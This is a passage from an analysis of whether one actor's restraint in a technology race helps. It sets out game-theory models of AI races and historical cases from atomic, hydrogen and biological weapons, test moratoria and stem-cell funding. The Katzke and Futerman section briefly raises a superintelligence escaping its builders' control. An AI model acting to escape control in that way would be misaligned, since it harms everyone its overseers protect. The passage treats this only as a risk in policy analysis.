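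It is less clear whether these arguments apply to companies and countries. Integrity in Williams's sense belongs to people who have built their lives around a commitment, and a company with changing owners and staff has no obvious equivalent. Parfit's argument applies more easily, since companies and governments can do harm together.

George's refusal may put the people the weapons might kill in more danger, since in Williams's description the research will probably go faster without him. Williams still thinks he would be right to refuse. The argument gives George a reason not to take part, and a person can act on that reason while admitting that the outcome may be worse. Anyone who also claims that refusing will reduce the danger is predicting what other people will do, and needs evidence for it.

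## What models of technology races predict when one actor slows down

Game theorists have built several models of how rivals respond when one of them holds back. The predictions differ, mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about what a racer gains, how many racers there are and whether the race ends when somebody wins.

### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The two games below use invented payoffs and differ only in what a developer gets by racing alone.

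| Outcome for one developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races while the rival holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Let t be the chance that the rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer can expect 4t from holding back and 5t + (1 − t), or 1 + 4t, from racing. Racing is better by 1 whatever t is, so trusting the rival doesn't help. In the assurance game, holding back is still worth 4t, but racing is worth only 3t + (1 − t), or 1 + 2t. Holding back is better when

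4t > 1 + 2t, which means t > ½

A developer should therefore hold back if it sees a 70 per cent chance that its rival will do the same (an expected payoff of 2.8, against 2.4 for racing), but should race if it puts that chance at 30 per cent (1.6 for racing, against 1.2 for holding back).

The difference matters more if one developer moves first and the rival can see it. In the assurance game, the rival prefers to join the pause, since that gives it 4 instead of 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival keeps racing, which gives it 5 and the first mover nothing. A developer may not know which game it is in. In Kydd's model of reassurance, benign players have assurance-game payoffs and hostile players have prisoner's-dilemma payoffs.

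Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that the usual case for racing to build human-level AI treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. They object that advocates of racing may overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

### When the winner also loses

A high enough chance of disaster turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as in Grace's arms-race example. With the payoffs above, and a payoff of 0 for losing control of the technology, this happens once a lone racer has more than a one-in-five chance of losing control.

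Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that people who want the United States to race for superintelligence should expect a large risk of losing control of it. They accept those people's assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and put survival first. A system that could defeat every army could also destroy the state that built it if it got out of control. A decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capabilities, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. A sudden jump leaves little time to work out how to control the system.

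They see two other dangers for the country leading the race. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished, since superintelligence could remove the rival's ability to retaliate. The few people in charge of a successful American project might also gain enough power to end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

In their illustrative payoffs, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and holding back alone 0. If t is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when 10t > 2t + (1 − t), so a state needs only slightly more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold is low because of the payoffs they chose, and another of their examples is much less favourable to restraint. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per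 cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. The danger to the winner is therefore not enough to produce restraint when the rival is too likely to build.

Katzke and Futerman hope that verification would lower that second figure. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This is probably their weakest assumption, since the companies closest to building superintelligence sell earlier versions of it to the public.

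*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the opposite case. In its model, if a rival would build an equally dangerous system almost at once, a state faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it goes first, so only the fear of coming second affects its decision whether to wait. The argument holds only if waiting does nothing to improve safety.

### A careful leader and a tempted laggard

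In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be for pausing to serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone, a figure they base on expert surveys. A pausing state takes full precautions and can still win, but is less likely to.

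Let C be the cost of catastrophe, measured against a gain of 1 from winning safely. Let p be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, W the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes everything), s the safety of racing (0.85) and B the boost a racer gets from skimping on safety. A state does better by pausing when:

- the rival pauses, if C ≥ W(1 − e^−B)·p / (1 − s) − 1
- the rival races, if C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)·p / (1 − s) − 1

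The table shows the results of these formulas with W = 1 and B = 1.5, first for equal rivals and then for a leader who would win 88 per cent of the time if both actors made the same choice.

| Stable outcome | Equal rivals | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | – |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races | – | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
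| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

When the leader pauses and the laggard races, as critics of restraint expect it to, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 per cent. But the chance of catastrophe also falls, from 15 per cent to just under 6, because the laggard wins only 38 per cent of the time. The leader prefers this result despite its smaller advantage.

This generously assumes that a leader who pauses is still more likely than not to finish first. If the leader dropped out and the laggard raced to certain victory, the risk would return to 15 per cent, and it would be higher still if the laggard were the more careless of the two. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they model a single decision by two states, and that the race ends with the first superintelligence. They also treat C as known, although governments act on what they believe it to be, and a leader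 worried about extinction could easily face a laggard who dismisses the danger.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that shared risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation when they are added to a model of the race.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race allows any number of teams and lets each decide how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set it up as follows:

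1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI works with probability s, using the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means ability matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

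Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than letting somebody else win. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss balance:

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

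If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The table gives the model's results for μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
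| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, because a team that rarely wins has little to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. Enmity between teams also increases it. More surprisingly, so does information about the teams' progress, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this information lack that incentive.

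On these figures, the risk falls by 6 to 10 percentage points if one of the five hostile teams drops out at random, whereas the objection to restraint implies that it would rise. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because all the teams follow the same rule and none is careful in the sense critics have in mind. If the team that left would have taken full precautions and had a good chance of winning, the risk could rise.

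When everyone's capability is public, it also matters which team leaves. The top team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader quits, the second team takes over with a lead over the third that is, on average, just as large, so the risk stays at 67 per cent. If the second team quits, the leader can be much more careful and the risk drops to about 38 per cent. If a team further back quits, nothing changes. These results assume that every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely. Under that assumption, a runner-up may do more good by stopping than the leader would.

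Having fewer teams generally lowers the risk, but it can raise it when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is more likely to win against fewer competitors. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from three teams to two raises the risk from 1.6 to 3 per cent.

The model assumes that a single winner determines the outcome. This is its most doubtful assumption for AI, because companies build in parallel and each adds its own risk. Teams in the model also choose their precautions only once, so they can't respond when a rival slows down.

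### The unilateralist's curse

Under the unilateralist's curse, a harmful step becomes more likely as more well-meaning actors become able to take it, so restraint by some of them can reduce the risk. If ten actors each have an independent 5 per cent chance of going ahead in error, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. If five of them rule out acting, it falls to about 23 per cent, even if the other five don't change their behaviour.

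Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a few European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could each act alone become less willing to do so, until the group is no longer biased towards action. The group might vote, or each member might demand better evidence when many others could also act. In one version of their model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever they estimate the value of acting to be above zero. With two possible actors, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if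 it is above 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error in the estimates.

Restraint by some actors is much less useful when another is determined to build. Suppose one of the ten has a 90 per cent chance of building and the other nine still have a 5 per cent chance each. The chance that somebody builds is about 94 per cent. If five of the cautious ones withdraw, it falls only to 92 per cent.

These figures also assume that AI companies make mistakes independently. But they read the same research and test their models in similar ways, so they may well make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were identical, ten companies would be no more dangerous than five. The model also assumes that the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it, which critics of restraint deny.

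*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the unilateralist's curse to superintelligence and cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aimed at general AI in 37 countries. If each project independently had a 5 per cent chance of going ahead, at least one almost certainly would. But very few of those projects could pay for a frontier model. If only three could, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 14 per cent, and it falls to under 10 per cent if one of the three withdraws.

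The curse can also work against restraint. If any single actor can block something worthwhile, the most pessimistic one decides whether it happens, and an agreement that needs every developer's signature gives each of them that power. Bostrom and colleagues also worry that history may be evidence against their principle, because much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't.

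### Races in which rivals can respond

AI companies can watch each other and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that do this continuously. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle, and it would end both firms' profits for good. Each firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

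In the simplest version, going past the safe level brings a constant risk λ per unit of time. The result then depends on two cutoffs:

| Risk | What is stable |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| λ between the two cutoffs | Either racing or keeping to the safe pace |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Keeping to the safe pace, but not permanent racing |

The term 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gains by racing. Below the lower cutoff, the firms earn more from racing together than they lose through the risk of disaster, so neither wants to slow down. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

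Between the cutoffs, a leader's slowdown works if the follower will also slow down once it has caught up. In the paper's example, the leader keeps to the safe pace while the follower races to catch up, and then both stay at the safe pace permanently. If the follower would keep racing after catching up, the leader's payoff is only about 1.5 per cent higher if it races at once (0.3448) than if it slows until the follower catches up (0.3396). Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing for a short time even if the follower never slows down.

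Whether a leader's pause has failed depends on how the follower behaves after it catches up. The follower would rush to catch up even if the pause were going to work, so the rush alone doesn't show that the pause has failed.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can hide new models for a while, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, ignorance instead makes everyone safer, because teams can't punish a cheat and can use information only to judge how close the race is. Since AI companies can respond to each other, the newer result is probably the better guide to whether they can sustain a slowdown. But it assumes that both firms know the risk and agree on where the safe level is, and real companies agree on neither.

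*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's advances, so when the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can spend that time on safety research.

How much a pause by the leader helps depends on when the danger ends. If it ends when the first country completes its programme, a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. If the follower carries on and completes its own programme, the pause cuts the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. The first result assumes that the winner makes the other country's AI safe, for example with a defensive intervention. This is one of the most important assumptions in these models, and nobody knows whether it is true.

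Some one-sided slowdowns in Gan's model even raise the total risk. Under one rule, the leader slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. This lowers the risk from its own AI alone from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the total from 80 to 97 per cent, even if the danger ends with the first arrival. The total rises because the leader slows down only when its systems are already very capable, and the follower gets close enough to add a large risk of its own. Gan stresses that the numbers are illustrative, and many come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Still, the model shows that a policy can increase the total risk while making a country's own AI safer.

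Rivals may also slow down a little without any agreement. In a model from Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), one lab cuts the share of its computing power used to make models more capable from 50 per cent to almost nothing. Its rivals respond by cutting theirs to 35 per cent, presumably because they have less reason to hurry. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. A rule that made every lab cut as deeply as the first would reduce it to about 6 per cent.

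People don't always behave like the players in such models. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A leader who slows down might therefore make its rivals more cautious, both by setting an example and by letting them catch up. But if they overtake it, the former leader will be more tempted to choose the unsafe option.

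## What happened when one side held back: weapons and stem cells

The models reach different conclusions partly because nobody knows how rivals behave when a competitor stops. A few historical cases provide a check on the models. The useful questions about each case are whether others went ahead, whether the restraint caused them to, whether defences suffered, and whether the side that held back could have caught up. Records usually answer the first question, but the second is much harder because it depends on what the others would have done without the restraint.

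### The German atomic bomb

The fear of a German bomb that later drove the Manhattan Project was sensible in 1939. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, and some of the world's best physicists had stayed in Germany. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and the work shrank to a modest reactor project that never achieved a sustained chain reaction. In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

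The following month, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. He had joined only because of the German threat. Almost everyone else stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

The Allies could hardly have known in 1941 how little Germany would do, so Germany's limited effort is weak evidence that they were wrong to start. But the people in charge knew by the end of 1944, and they barely changed their plans. Rotblat later recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If he remembered correctly, the Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the reason to continue before anyone had confirmed that Germany was no longer a competitor.

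The Soviet Union did build a bomb, and tested it in August 1949, but the American project had helped. Soviet designers closely copied the American plutonium bomb using information from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Fuchs also attended a secret conference there on the hydrogen bomb in 1946, according to a 1990 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Soviet Union would probably have built both weapons eventually, but its spies could only steal work that the Americans had done.

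The attempt to keep nuclear results from Germany, which Grace cites, had mixed success. Early in 1939 Szilárd asked colleagues in several countries not to publish measurements that bore on a chain reaction. One laboratory, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, defeated this effort by publishing in April, and within days German scientists were writing to their government about the military possibilities. In 1940, during the war, American and British physicists mostly kept quiet. Szilárd and Enrico Fermi denied Germany a useful result by holding back a measurement showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German physicists, whose own measurement had probably used impure graphite, relied on scarce heavy water from Norway instead. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

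### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, a group led by the physicist Edward Teller wanted a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The bomb would use a fission bomb to ignite fusion fuel, and could be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start the programme. All eight who attended the meeting in October 1949 advised against it.

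In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reconstructs the advisers' reasoning from the declassified report. The advisers opposed the Super, but they wanted more fission bombs, particularly for the battlefield, and supported research on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. They thought a concerted effort to build the Super had a better than even chance of success within five years.

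Six of the eight wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the Super, hoping the example would help limit war. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect another country's test, so the pledge might work without inspectors.

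The advisers accepted that the Soviets might go ahead, but argued that an American Super wouldn't deter them from building one. They said America's large stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet Super about as effectively as another Super could. Teller's side argued that the Soviets would eventually succeed, so holding back would make America a second-class power at best. President Truman agreed with Teller's side and ordered the programme early in 1950.

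According to York, both countries began high-priority programmes between late 1949 and early 1950, after years of study. Neither was waiting to see what the other decided. An essay in The New York Review of Books adds that the two governments never asked each other whether there was an alternative, so nobody found out how Moscow would have answered Fermi and Rabi's invitation.

York then asks what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviets had not. He assumes that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs, and would have started a crash programme after the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1953 that used some fusion fuel but was not a true superbomb.

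| First true superbomb test | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1952 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 |
| Soviet Union | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the American test would have come between two months before the Soviet one and five months after it. York thinks that gap would have mattered little, because a country needs several years to turn a successful test into a large stock of weapons. In the meantime the United States would have had a half-megaton fission bomb, which it tested in November 1952 as a backup. It also had far more bombs of all kinds, with about 2,400 by 1955 compared with perhaps 200 for the Soviet Union.

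York's probable case is less secure than his worst case. He expects a Soviet delay partly because there would have been no American test in 1952. That test showed the Soviets that a much bigger bomb was possible, and its fallout may have held clues to the design, though Soviet weapons scientists later said they had learned nothing useful from the fallout. York also assumes that the Americans would have found the crucial design idea a few years later, when they needed it. In reality Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found it while preparing a test that was a response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Faster computers and the research on boosting would have helped, but the Americans might still have found the idea later than York assumes.

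Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from building it. He thought Stalin and his circle would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and exploited it as soon as they could. This is strong evidence against the majority's hope that an American example would influence Moscow, at least before Stalin died in 1953.

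It is a much weaker answer to York, who already assumes that the Soviets would have gone ahead. He argues that America could have let Stalin exploit its restraint for a few years without serious harm, because it had other bombs to deter him and would have kept up enough related research to restart quickly. York also thinks the delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, were both in power. He puts the chance that they would have agreed to stop the superbomb at much less than even, but thinks the possibility of an agreement was worth a small risk.

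### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, the decision that later encouraged Joy. The United States destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, only months before the country signed the convention banning such weapons.

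The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Seven or eight reserve plants could together have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 the Soviets had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

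Of these cases, this one looks most like what critics of restraint predict, because a less scrupulous rival secretly continued after the careful side had stopped. But there is little evidence that it continued for that reason. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, when no other country had one, and had kept going through several changes of enemy.

The expansion seems to have had largely domestic causes. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev backed Trofim Lysenko's bogus biology until 1964. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up with Western genetic engineering, and reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His ally, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the military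 programme and faced opposition from officers who thought biological weapons were useless. Zilinskas suggests that the American decision may have strengthened those officers' case. If so, American restraint slightly hindered the Soviet programme, but Smirnov overcame the opposition.

Continuing the American programme might even have helped the Soviets. Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in American work from before 1969. The Pentagon had also carelessly published technical details of its biological munitions, which the Soviets apparently copied.

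Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. The KGB told weapons scientists this at compulsory briefings, and Smirnov probably argued that Washington had just moved the work to companies and universities. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence agencies must have known this was false but didn't necessarily tell the people below them.

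The FBI and the US Army had been giving the Soviets false information about American weapons research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow, until mid-1971, that a secret American programme continued. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, suggested such stories may have encouraged the Soviets. At the least, Soviet officials appear to have made more anthrax because they wrongly thought the Americans were making it too. But in 2014, after interviewing former officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the false stories had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both claims could be true if the mistake changed how much anthrax the Soviets made but not whether they had a programme.

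Weak verification better explains how the Soviets kept their programme hidden than why they wanted the weapons. Britain's draft of the convention had provided for on-site inspections and a ban on research, but the Americans and Soviets removed both. Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret among six reasons for expanding it, and the West learned its scale only after a scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Inspections might have deterred the Soviets, but more likely the Soviets would have refused to sign.

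Even a country that had really given up these weapons had trouble proving it. Journalists watched the Americans destroy theirs, and in August 1972 four Soviet officials toured laboratories that were being converted to cancer research. Their leader, the health minister Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial. The Americans had no way to prove to him that they didn't have another weapons laboratory somewhere else.

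Discovery did not quickly end the Soviet programme either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it, without success.

The American decision allowed defensive research to continue, but Zilinskas judges that all NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack with these pathogens. An American weapons programme might have improved their defences slightly, though it would not have revealed which modified strains the Soviets had chosen. The United States never tried to catch up. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, though they could reach Europe and China. Much of the danger therefore fell on countries that had played no part in Nixon's decision.

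### Nuclear gestures

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain went ahead with the tests they had planned for that year, and the Soviets started again in the autumn. From November, all three stopped while they negotiated. They had no treaty and no inspectors, and France, which was preparing its first bomb, took no part.

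This moratorium lasted almost three years. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing after giving notice, and France tested its bomb two months later. On 1 September 1961 the Soviets abruptly resumed. They had secretly prepared dozens of tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever. The Americans tested underground within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April.

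The Soviets therefore gained a head start of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing. They blamed the French tests and the Berlin crisis for their decision to resume. American restraint seems unlikely to have been the cause, since they would presumably have tested throughout without a moratorium. But the moratorium did favour the side that secretly prepared to break it. The damage was limited, because the United States could still retaliate against any attack, and within two years the same three countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

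Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and repeatedly extended the halt, but the United States kept testing. It carried out more than twenty tests before the Soviets resumed in February 1987. Those tests didn't depend on the halt, since the United States had already been testing regularly. The Soviets lost nearly nineteen months of testing but kept their arsenal. They also gained from the halt, because in 1986 they let scientists working with an American environmental group set up seismic instruments near their main test site, which made it harder to argue that Moscow would never accept monitoring on its own soil.

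The most successful gesture came on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical (short-range, battlefield) nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. Gorbachev largely reciprocated on 5 October (Sokov and Potter 2018, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*). Bush and Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, added further measures in January 1992.

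The American stockpile fell from about 21,400 warheads in 1990 to about 11,000 in 1994. Koch (2018), who worked on arms control in Bush's White House, says in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that no other period saw such a large numerical cut in so short a time. Some of the reduction would probably have happened anyway as the Cold War ended. Soviet figures are less reliable, because estimates of the tactical arsenal differ by thousands of warheads and, as Eli Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, the pledges were neither legally binding nor verifiable.

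Bush encouraged the Soviets to reciprocate, but most of his measures did not depend on their answer, according to a passage by Koch quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016). He moved quickly because a failed coup in Moscow that August had raised doubts about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* explains that a treaty would have taken too long. His staff prepared the plan in three weeks.

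The timing made Soviet reciprocation unusually likely, because Gorbachev was already willing. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. The Americans also gave up little that they valued. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* reported that strategists outside the administration had questioned the need for these weapons since the Warsaw Pact collapsed in 1989. Bush's ban on carrying tactical weapons at sea applied in "normal circumstances", which the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* reads as reserving the right to redeploy them in a crisis. The episode fits Osgood's advice to stay protected while making concessions, but it is much weaker evidence that a rival will give up a weapon it still wants.

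### American limits on stem-cell research

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists usually obtained them by destroying embryos. Private donors, companies and states could still fund research on newer lines.

The objection here was ethical and nobody feared a catastrophe, so the question of neglected defences doesn't arise. But scientists publish their results, which makes it possible to measure where the work went far more precisely than with secret weapons. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, did this as follows:

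1. They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list of important work that the National Institutes of Health had compiled in 2001.
2. They counted the later papers that cited each one, year by year until 2007, and separated those with American lead authors from the rest.
3. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. This was also an American breakthrough of 1998, but the new policy didn't touch it.
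4. They compared the American share in the two fields, adjusting for the year and the age of each paper.

The comparison with RNA interference matters because other countries were getting better at biology anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American citations of the stem-cell papers grew by 20 per cent while foreign ones tripled, and that both tripled for RNA interference. American stem-cell research would have reached (1.2 ÷ 3) ÷ (3 ÷ 3) = 0.4 of its expected level, or 60 per cent below it, even though it had grown.

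By this measure, American work was about 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below in 2002–03 and 29 per cent below in 2004–07. By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically significant. The policy was announced in August 2001, so it could hardly have affected many papers published that year. Furman and colleagues plausibly attribute the 2001 fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but this means their estimates don't isolate the effect of the funding rules.

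The recovery was uneven. The 25 leading American universities lost about 33 per cent on average and almost fully recovered after 2003, while other institutions lost about 46 per cent and recovered only partly. Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard's stem-cell institute, founded in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006 and kept this work physically separate from anything that used federal funds. Researchers without such backing had less choice, and even some at well-known institutes held back. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field because of the time and resources it took.

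Foreign partners also helped. Papers written jointly by American and foreign scientists fell below the expected level in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone fell much further below it. So part of the work moved abroad, but often with Americans still involved.

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, however, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found no significant overall effect of the policy. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and credited 34 per cent to the United States, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference. Both results could be right, because a sharp fall followed by a recovery can barely show in a total for the whole decade, particularly when most of the papers were published late in the decade.

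Research also shifted in ways the overall figure doesn't show. Within the United States, it concentrated in the states that funded it, especially California and Massachusetts. American scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. The derivation of new cell lines, which the policy targeted, declined in the United States relative to other stem-cell work, while permissive countries did more of it. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people said that American reluctance had made the field a good one to enter.

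This is the clearest evidence in these cases that one country's restraint drew others in. Yet even though many countries wanted the technology and small laboratories could work on it, the United States largely recovered within about six years. Its rule left most sources of money open. A full ban might have been harder to recover from, because American scientists couldn't have used private money to keep their laboratories going.

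### What the record leaves out

| Case | Did others go ahead? | Did restraint cause it? | Did defences suffer? | Could the restrainer catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Germany never came close; the Soviet Union succeeded in 1949 | No, since the United States never stopped | Untested | Untested |
| Hydrogen bomb, had America waited | Almost certainly | No, the Soviet programme was under way | Probably not, given the fission bombs | Probably, within months |
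| Biological weapons, 1969 | Yes, in secret | Probably not | Perhaps a little | It didn't try |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Yes, after almost three years | No, but it rewarded secret preparation | Not seriously | Yes, within a year |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Yes, openly | No | Not seriously | Yes |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | No, the Soviet Union made similar cuts | – | No | Not needed |
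| Stem-cell funding, 2001 | Yes | Partly | – | Largely, by 2007 |

In these few cases, rivals usually went ahead, though mostly for reasons of their own. But the cases are famous largely because somebody went ahead or because two great powers were involved. When everyone quietly drops a technology, there are no tests or defectors to record. In 1950 Szilárd described a hydrogen bomb wrapped in cobalt, whose fallout might kill everyone on Earth. As far as anyone knows, no country has ever deployed one, and hardly anybody studies why not. Grace lists the moratorium that early genetic engineers organised on some of their own experiments, which also gets far less attention than nuclear weapons.

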